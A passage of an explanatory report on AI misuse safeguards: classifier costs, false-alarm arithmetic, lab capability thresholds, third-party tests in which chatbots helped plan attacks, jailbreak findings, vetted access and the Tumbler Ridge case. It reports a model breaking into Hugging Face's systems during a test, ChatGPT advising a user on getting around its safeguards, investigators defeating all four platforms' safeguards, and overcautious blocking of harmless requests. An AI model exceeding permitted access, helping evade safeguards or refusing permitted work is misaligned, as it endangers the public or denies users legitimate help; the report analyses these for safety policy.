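| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 and reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The computing figure reflects a real change in design, but most of the drop in refusals must have come from something else, such as better training or a different cut-off score. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of requests. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs, but it needed far less computing and,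 in Anthropic's tests, was harder to jailbreak.

In January 2026, Amodei said that classifiers made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. The 1% figure is for one large model, and a classifier of a given size makes up a larger share of the cost when the model it guards is cheaper to run, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

Monitoring a company's own models for actions taken without permission costs more. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of this kind adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI introduced it after one of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The 20% figure doesn't measure the cost of catching malicious users.

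### Finding 100 conversations in 100 million

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious conversations are very rare. Suppose an imaginary service has 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. A second, independent check then keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

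| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Left after the detector | 95 | about 100,000 |
| Left after the second check | about 90 | about 1,000 |

The second stage removes 99,000 false alarms but also drops five malicious conversations. It raises the share of flagged conversations that are malicious from about one in 1,050 to one in 12. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each conversation, the company would need about a dozen full-time reviewers after the second stage, compared with more than 1,000 after the first.

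By the same arithmetic, improving the first detector would help most by reducing false alarms. Cutting its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would spare 90,000 harmless conversations a day, while raising its catch rate from 95% to 99% would find four more malicious ones. A company that advertises only how many attacks its classifier stops leaves out the false alarm rate, which determines whether anyone can use the warnings.

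This calculation assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. But both checks may flag a toxicology lecture for the same reason. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 20,000 would remain, and the company would need about 200 reviewers. Reading conversations at random would not help, because a daily sample of 10,000 would contain a malicious conversation only about one day in a hundred.

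A company needs more evidence before taking actions that could do more harm. Sending a conversation to a second program harms nobody, and Anthropic's probe does this with about 5.5% of traffic. Blocking an answer annoys the user. Suspending an account can interrupt someone's work, and reporting them to the police could harm them much more, so a company would be reckless to do either when only one alarm in 1,050 is real.

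Counting each user's alarms over time helps, because someone planning a complex attack must ask many questions, but honest specialists also ask many. A biologist who sends 5,000 requests a year to a service with a 0.1% false-alarm rate can expect five alarms from harmless requests. Suspending everyone with three alarms would remove many of the people with the best reasons to use the model.

BioWatch, an American government programme to detect the release of biological agents in cities, often raised alarms over naturally occurring microbes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these false alarms undermined trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly. Reviewers at an AI company who see a thousand harmless conversations for every dangerous one could likewise start dismissing the dangerous ones.

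### When the stronger layers switch on

Because strong safeguards cost money and block some honest users, companies reserve the strictest ones for models that could do serious damage. They define a dangerous level of ability in advance, test each new model against it, and add protections if the model reaches that level or comes too close.

Anthropic called its sets of protections AI Safety Levels. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under Level 3, or ASL-3, and did the same with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. In the policy then in force, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer builds its recommendations around numbered levels.

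The 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers "at least as robust as" the original Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and measures to prevent theft of the model.

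The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred specialists. Anthropic then extends protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request. This threshold is aimed at a group more like Aum Shinrikyo than a lone attacker. Members of such a group could spend months on a jailbreak, so a classifier that only stops amateurs would be inadequate.

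OpenAI has two capability levels for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. A model at the High level must have safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives "novice" users meaningful help in creating known threats, according to the threshold quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws.

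OpenAI began strengthening its biology safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High level. In early August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused whatever internal work with the model did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model, and two days later it released the model with additional safeguards. The second version of the company's framework dates from April 2025, but Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting it again in August 2026 because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

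Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework, which calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". It too covers help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The company uses tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels.

A threshold's baseline can matter as much as its wording. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each company could say that its latest model adds little to what competitors already offer, even as the companies' models together made an attack much easier.

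The thresholds are still vague. They refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help but, unlike Righetti's proposed test, don't put a number on it, and companies have mostly small, written trials to judge by. OpenAI's decision to act on Astra before it was sure was sensible given such evidence, because waiting for proof could delay safeguards until after an attack. And since the thresholds are about catastrophe, none of them is designed to trigger stronger safeguards against a shooting or a home-made bomb.

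### The same question from a student, a nurse and an attacker

Suppose three people ask which household cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. One is a student revising for an exam, one is a nurse whose patient has inhaled something, and one wants to hurt someone. If they type the same words, a classifier that receives only those words must treat them alike. More computing power would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

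A company therefore has to judge the question rather than the person asking it. A question about the dangers of a household chemical is easy to judge. Many people need the answer for their own safety, and an attacker could read the warning on the bottle, so refusing would prevent almost nothing. A request for help scaling up production of a restricted chemical is also fairly easy to judge. Few honest people need a chatbot's help with that, and an attacker might not find the help elsewhere. It would make sense to answer the first question and refuse the second even if exactly one attacker asked each.

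Many dual-use questions fall between these extremes. Asking users to explain themselves provides limited protection, because an attacker can also claim to be a nurse. A model that relied on such claims would help convincing liars and refuse honest people who hadn't thought to give a reason.

A model can sometimes avoid the choice by answering only part of a question. The nurse needs to know the symptoms and the treatment, which are of little use to someone trying to make a poison. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at giving safe answers to unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. It also reports improvement in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. For example, a question about poison is more worrying if the user has spent an hour describing their hatred of a colleague. But the company is still guessing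 at intent, and to guess better it has to examine more of what its users write.

Many of the harmless requests that safeguards wrongly refuse come from honest experts. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An average refusal rate does not show this. If life scientists sent 1% of all requests but received half of the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the model refused one in 40 of their requests.

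Cybersecurity experts have the same problem, because fixing a flaw can require proof that an intruder could use it. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or block legitimate work, including this kind, and would do so more at launch than it ultimately intended. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities, so the help people could get depended on who they were as well as what they asked.

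## How well do safeguards hold up when they are tested?

Most of the popular AI models that outsiders tested in late 2025 and 2026 gave some help to a person who seemed to be planning a shooting or a bombing. Safeguards against biological weapons held up considerably better, at least at the companies that had worked hardest on them. The testers chose different models, persisted to different degrees and counted different things as help, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

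### One question, one answer

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) introduced in July, is about the easiest test a safeguard could face. The organisation put nearly 2,500 questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four available only from their developers. It asked each question separately, in English, and did not follow up, rephrase after a refusal or try a jailbreak. The questions covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list.

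The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a test that looked only for a refusal would have counted those answers as refusals. About a third of all responses gave usable uplift, meaning help beyond what someone could easily find by searching the web. If full refusals gave no uplift, that is about three in four of the remaining responses. To measure uplift, the organisation had a program run equivalent searches, gathered what a competent person would have found in a similar time, and graded the difference.

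Third parties had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of the 27 models, and these two complied with nearly every request. If every model faced the same number of questions, leaving these two out would lower the share of useful answers only from about a third to a little over a quarter. The average also gives a small model with few users the same weight as ChatGPT, so it doesn't reflect what a typical user would experience.

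The organisation also varied the reason the user gave while leaving the technical content of the request unchanged. The models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was openly harmful and 42% when it was legitimate. The 17% is surprisingly high given that the user had announced a wish to hurt people, though the two altered models could account for about seven of those percentage points. The 42% is harder to judge, because a model that answers genuine researchers will also answer some people posing as researchers, and the benchmark counts both as failures. Still, an attacker can change the stated reason without any technical skill, so a safeguard that depends on it mainly stops attackers who admit their purpose.

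The subject of a request mattered as much as its stated purpose. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives and other edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons, or getting hold of firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security, which means keeping a plan hidden from the police and other opponents. Unlike helping with improvised chemical weapons, some of that compliance is defensible, because journalists protecting a source and people hiding from a violent partner ask similar questions and far outnumber terrorists among chatbot users.

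Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked as the safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Apart from the two altered models, two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Each score is based on only about 90 questions and has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way, so the gap between the top and the bottom is more reliable than the exact order. Falcon3's high rank still shows that an open-weight model can refuse harmful requests well in the form its developer published.

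CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported a larger round of tests in October, covering more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, some of which began "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm". Three in five models failed. The pass mark was strict, so this result is not necessarily much worse than July's. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model with a 1% chance of giving such an answer to each question on these subjects would have a 63% chance of failing a test that contained 100 of them.

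A strict rule makes sense for mass-casualty weapons, where one useful answer may be enough for an attacker. It is less useful for distinguishing slightly unsafe models from very unsafe ones. The three in five models that failed appear to include altered models, all of which failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 in its original form, so refusing plain questions well doesn't require a new or expensive model. Meta said it evaluates its models for safety and that its policies prohibit harmful uses. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models they tested.

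### Ten chatbots and a violent teenager

A person planning an attack may reveal a lot before asking for anything dangerous. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, worked with CNN to test whether chatbots would notice. *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, an Engadget article, reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The boys they played first seemed troubled, then asked about earlier acts of violence, and finally asked about targets and weapons.

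The chatbots helped in about 75% of their responses. Perplexity helped in every test and Meta AI in 97% of them. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, sometimes encouraged violence.

OpenAI objected to the study. The 75% figure has several limitations. "Help" can include an address or a fact about a weapon that any search engine would provide, and the researchers did not measure how much better off the user was. Answers from the same conversation are also not independent, because a chatbot that misses the danger at the start will probably keep missing it. CCDH campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies and chose the scenarios itself. The companies have since replaced many of the models tested.

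None of this explains the differences between the chatbots. All ten faced the same scenarios, so a generous definition of help would have raised every company's figure, yet Claude mostly refused while Perplexity never did. Companies can also hardly use the usual dual-use argument that blocking such answers would inconvenience many honest users. A question about a building's address is harmless from most people, but not from a boy who has just been talking about school shootings.

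### The American government's covert tests

Auditors at GAO, the congressional watchdog, examined what a persistent user could get from the four most used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They worked from December 2025 to October 2026 and ran the covert tests in spring 2026. With advice from experts, they chose two scenarios, a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

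All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The plans named targets and methods. Two proposed an exact date and time, while another suggested only a season. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them all with well-known techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance of the places named in them and interviews with experts. One expert was the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

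GAO redacted details that could help an attacker and published the results under the labels Platform A to Platform D, so outsiders cannot tell which company did worst. A ranking would mean little because GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform and the two scenarios were not equally difficult. The tests also do not show how often an ordinary user would succeed. They do suggest that the safeguards often fail against people as determined as the investigators, because if the safeguards stopped half of such attempts, all four would succeed only about one time in 16.

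The four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The improvements may be real, and GAO's results don't show how the new models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released would perform. But the companies could have said much the same before the tests, when they already had several layers of protection and were improving them. Only repeating the tests would show whether the safeguards now work better. Kevin Walsh, the GAO official in charge, accepted that the companies were working on the problem but still concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its present state.

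GAO counts the suspended accounts as failed safeguards because the investigators still got their plan, but a real plotter in the same position would have triggered alerts at the company during the planning, perhaps several times. An alert that doesn't stop the conversation can still lead to an arrest if someone reviews it and knows what to do next, but the tests did not measure whether that would happen.

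### The best-defended subjects

Companies have worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons, and testers have found these harder to get past. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% in the company's own test. A computer program generated those attempts, though, and a patient person may find weaknesses that a program does not.

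By late 2025, specialists at AISI, the British government's institute, had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, but the work was getting harder. For biological misuse, the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart, an increase of about forty times. AISI's specialists are some of the most practised jailbreakers in the world, while GAO used common techniques, so their times are not directly comparable with GAO's 12 hours.

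AISI's specialists also see more than an attacker would. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI worked with the institute from May to August 2025 to prevent biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The company gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without any protection, its internal policy guidance, and access to the programs that monitor conversations. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude and to its classifiers. Testers who can see how a defence works should find holes faster than an outsider, and the company can then fix them before an attacker finds them. If testers need hours to break a safeguard under these conditions, an outsider would probably need longer.

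The best safeguards take skill and repeated attempts to get past. This is a serious defence against a lone actor, who may not have the skill and whose repeated attempts could attract attention. It is weaker against a well-organised group, which could hire someone with the skill or buy a jailbreak from a person who has already found one. AISI broke every system it tried, so even the best safeguards are difficult, but not impossible, to get past.

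Few companies have built defences this good. In the July benchmark, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or CBRN weapons that went beyond publicly available information, and nine gave technically accurate material that an attacker could act on. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared companies' safeguards in 2026 and also found that protection varies widely by company and subject.

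### Why protection is uneven

Companies protect most heavily against the catastrophes named in their safety policies. Governments have reinforced this choice through their reviews of models before release, which, according to Tech Against Terrorism, focus on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. The published test results follow the same priorities. GNET found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the kinds of content it checks, and that Anthropic's reports on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a scenario for testers. Neither company defines the word in those reports. Google's report on Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar passage.

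Companies have decent reasons to begin with safeguards against plagues, where the potential death toll is enormous and broad refusals cause honest users little trouble. Cooks, hunters, novelists and worried parents ask about knives all the time, however, and an attacker needs hardly any information to use one. This explains some of the difference between the refusal rates of 80% for explosives and a third for edged weapons. Raising the second rate to 80% would annoy many people and do very little to prevent attacks.

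But this does not excuse the whole pattern, because improvised chemical weapons are no more part of ordinary life than explosives are, and the models refused less than half as many requests about them as about explosives. Tech Against Terrorism suggests that developers trained their models on the questions they expected, and explosives are the most recognisable threat. The CCDH study supports that explanation. Chatbots from large, well-funded companies helped with requests about school shootings despite plain warning signs. One chatbot performed well, which shows that doing better was technically possible.

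A test has to include harmless requests to show whether a model's safeguards block only the dangerous ones. Suppose one model refuses every dangerous request and also 60% of the harmless ones, while another refuses 95% of the dangerous requests and only 2% of the harmless ones. A test that counted only refusals would rank the first model higher, although few people would want to use it. The tests by Tech Against Terrorism, CCDH and GAO all used dangerous requests, so a company could improve its results in any of them by making its model refuse everything.

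Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that avoids this problem. It pairs harmful and harmless requests about the same kind of danger and combines the results into one score, with more weight on refusing the harmful ones. Some of the harmful requests use common tricks for defeating a refusal. The testers query hosted models through the companies' own services, so the score reflects the surrounding safeguards. They run open-weight models on their own computers without those safeguards, as an attacker could. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the index fair, but it excludes the questions about knives, firearms and secrecy where models differ most and people disagree about the right answer.

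### The next chatbot along

Someone refused by one model can try another. If three companies' models would each help with a request one time in four, and their mistakes were unrelated, someone who tried all three would have a 58% chance of getting help. The CCDH results are worse than that, because Perplexity helped every time and anyone Claude refused could have used it instead. For the subjects that study covered, a modest improvement at the least careful company would protect the public much more than a further improvement at the most careful one.

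An attacker who switches to a less guarded model may get a less capable one, which matters for complex weapons. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested the hosted version of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Its safeguards did nothing to stop it from trying to write attacks on software. In a practice attack with 32 steps, however, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American systems reached 28.5. A less guarded model is little help to an attacker who needs the last few steps if it cannot complete them, but any chatbot is capable enough to help someone choose a crowded place.

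Weak protection against ordinary violence is a problem for the whole industry, but strong protection against biological misuse can still work if only a few companies have it, as long as their models remain well ahead of the rest. If open-weight models keep trailing by only six months to a year, a refusal by the best model delays an attacker by about that long.

Some people may still give up after a refusal they could easily have got around, especially if the chatbot tries to talk them out of an attack. Nobody has measured how many users give up after a refusal and how many try elsewhere. The tests cannot measure this because the people in them were paid to continue.

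### What a plan is worth to an attacker

GAO found the plans viable in the sense that experts thought they could work. The investigators did not build a bomb or damage a substation, so the tests do not show whether someone with such a plan could carry it out. GAO acknowledges on its summary page that the information was not new, and says that AI reduced the work from weeks or months to hours. The "weeks or months" figure is the auditors' estimate, because the study had no comparison group working without AI. For the same reason, the tests do not measure uplift in the way the laboratory trials do.

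How much the saved time matters depends on how the attacker would otherwise have used it. Some attackers in Zhang's data prepared within days, so they did not spend months on research. A detailed plan might help some attackers like these kill more people than a crude one would. Others would ignore it because they already have a gun, a grudge and a chosen location. The person who gains most is probably serious enough to want a plan but would give up during weeks of reading.

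A plan also helps an attacker more when the steps after it are easy. Most novices in Active Site's trial failed at the laboratory work even with AI. Someone planning a shooting in a country where guns are on sale faces no comparable obstacle. Bombs fall in between, since an attacker has to get the materials and can die assembling them. The same quality of advice may therefore bring a gunman much closer to an attack than it would bring a would-be bioterrorist, which is a reason to worry that safeguards are weakest against gunmen.

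Evidence from outside laboratories is mixed. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of Anthropic's model, as the company disclosed in September 2026. Building a missile takes precise manufacturing and repeated tests, and advice is a small part of the work. These are isolated cases, and the shootings don't show what the gunmen would have done without a chatbot.

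Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the GAO study, said that unless Congress acts, the question is "when — not if" someone will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Her claim goes further than the study's evidence. The GAO tests measured how easily a determined person can get a plan, but they could not measure how many such people there are or how many of them lack only a plan. She may still be right, given how many people use AI products and how many attackers already consult them.

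Testers could better estimate whether a plan would lead to an attack without endangering anyone. They could give ordinary volunteers the same task with and without AI, as the biology trials do, and ask police officers who have investigated real plots to judge the results without knowing which involved AI. The volunteers should include people who have never tried to get past a safeguard, because most attackers haven't either. GAO's investigators were professionals with time and expert advice, so what they obtained in 12 hours is close to the most that a safeguard has to stop a lone attacker from obtaining. The typical attacker may give up after the first refusal or suspended account.

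## Who should get the most capable AI, and when should a company call the police?

A classifier has to treat a virologist and a terrorist alike if they type the same question. Vetted access avoids this because the company checks who a user is before relaxing some safeguards for them, and keeps those safeguards in place for everyone else.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its strongest model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block or limit its help in the riskier parts of biology and cybersecurity. Mythos gives more help in those fields, but only to users Anthropic has vetted.

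This arrangement grew out of a staged release in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from the public. According to Anthropic's announcement, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They used the model to look for flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. That is a strong argument for giving defenders access first, although the figure counts discoveries rather than repairs, and attackers can use a flaw until someone repairs it.

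Security workers can now apply through a standing scheme, whose terms appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October it has had three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating intrusions, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Attacking systems, with permission, to test them | The same for critical systems such as power grids |
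| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Those applying for Red Team Access also need evidence that they do red-team work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in all three tiers, and Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do to look for misuse.

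OpenAI runs similar schemes. The mid-2026 terms in its *Trusted Access for Cyber* let approved users test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. For biology, OpenAI vets organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and members must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Organisations that pass a separate review can use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model.

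An honest virologist in such a scheme no longer has to show good intentions with every question to get past a classifier. The company benefits too, because it knows who its riskiest users are and can hold their employers to a contract.

### What an identity check misses

Someone who steals a vetted account can use its access without being vetted. Since 1 September, individual members of OpenAI's cyber scheme have had to log in with a physical security key, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. Anthropic requires its members to replace, at least every seven days, the digital keys their software uses to reach Claude, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. Both companies also forbid members to share their access with outsiders, though Anthropic lets security firms apply for separate approval to serve clients.

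Insiders are harder to stop. Bruce Ivins, the government researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would have passed almost any check of identity, employer and scientific purpose. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, September 2026) reported that scientists were among the people Anthropic had caught misusing its models. OpenAI asks biology customers to confirm that they have insider-risk controls, such as background checks where appropriate and a named person who watches for threats. It therefore depends on employers for much of the vetting and largely has to take their word for it. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, an application page for its cyber scheme, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

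Vetting can still greatly reduce the risk by making the group with access smaller. If one user in a million were dangerous, a scheme with 50,000 members would have about a 5% chance of including a dangerous user. But a dangerous expert can do much more with the AI's help than a dangerous novice can.

The same checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's cyber scheme is closed to users of its free plan, and an independent researcher can get only the lowest tier of access. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A good laboratory or security team in a poorer country may lack the paperwork that big companies have ready, even if nobody doubts its purpose.

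Access has also depended on nationality. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to American customers from April until September, when, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations elsewhere could also apply. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations in September, while it discussed wider access with the US government. In June, US export controls had forced the company to withdraw Mythos 5. A foreign hospital that relies on such a model for its defence could lose it because of a US government decision.

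This exclusion does less harm in cybersecurity than in biology, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Biology has no equivalent of such a repair, so a laboratory that cannot use the model during an outbreak gains little from a Boston laboratory's access to it.

### What honest users lose

Soon after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a scientist who models diseases for the Gates Foundation complained that its safeguards switched him to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at the start of nearly every session. This happened once when he had typed only "hello" (*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). His report concerns one account, and a technical fault may explain it, but other users also reported problems with harmless messages.

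Anthropic's figures are better evidence of how often this happened. In August, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards, and in testing these switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. If the new safeguards protect the public as well as the old ones did, more than four in five of the earlier interruptions did nothing to protect the public. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per programming session, partly because the company began to let ordinary users search for software flaws. Anthropic gives no starting figure for either drop, so the percentages don't show how many people the safeguards interrupt.

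Progress has also reversed. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the June withdrawal, it acknowledged that a new classifier would flag harmless programming requests more often.

Comparing Fable with Mythos gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for the average user, because the underlying model is the same. On one programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference too small to mean much. But the safeguards affect some users more than these averages suggest. In August, Anthropic said Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so a drug researcher outside the vetted scheme had to use a weaker model for that work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* likewise acknowledges that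 standard safeguards create "high friction for some researchers".

Vetted users still run into blocks, and Anthropic warns members of its cyber scheme that Claude may refuse work their tier allows. Vetting helps more when approval is quick, but in late 2026 reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the promised two weeks.

### Tumbler Ridge

A company that monitors its users for misuse will sometimes learn that one of them may be about to hurt people. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the system scans for signs of violence, among other things. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

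About a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed whether to refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations to the police. Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that a group of staff debated a referral and decided against it. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, the government of British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused. No court has tested that allegation. OpenAI's rule at the time called for a referral only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company judged that the conversations did not meet that standard.

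The user opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI contacted Canada's national police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, only after the shooting. The province says company representatives met its officials the next day, at a previously arranged meeting, and did not mention the account. Later that month, OpenAI's head of policy and other staff met members of Canada's cabinet in Ottawa, and ministers afterwards called the meeting "disappointing". *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that the company then disclosed the second account and told the government it would refer the first one to the police if it found it today. OpenAI has since promised to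 get better at detecting banned users who return and to adopt new procedures for referring threats, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

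Survivors and bereaved families sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Thirty new plaintiffs later brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit in September, arguing that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that the matter belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records were. The province replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to contact the RCMP.

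On 3 December, a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the chat records secret. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered the release of most of them on 8 December, but held back the passages about weapons and explosives. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The magazine *Mother Jones* had already reported that the chatbot advised the user on getting around its safeguards and on improving a device she had made for ammunition. The RCMP's investigation was still open.

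Four days after the ruling, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. It said it was unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. California courts have required therapists to protect the intended victim in such cases since *Tarasoff* in 1976. OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company said ChatGPT had refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

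Those numbers help OpenAI answer the charge that its chatbot simply did as it was told, but they are less helpful on the question of reporting. A program that just counted refusals would have picked out this user, unless heavy users often get 1,800 of them. She also kept asking despite the refusals.

### How certain should a company be before it calls?

OpenAI's old rule required a threat to be imminent before the company referred a user to police. The shooting was eight months away when staff reviewed the account, so a strict reading would have ruled out a referral even if they had been sure she was dangerous. Imminence is a poor test for attacks that take months to prepare, which police have the most time to prevent. It may also miss someone who writes every week about killing classmates but never mentions a date.

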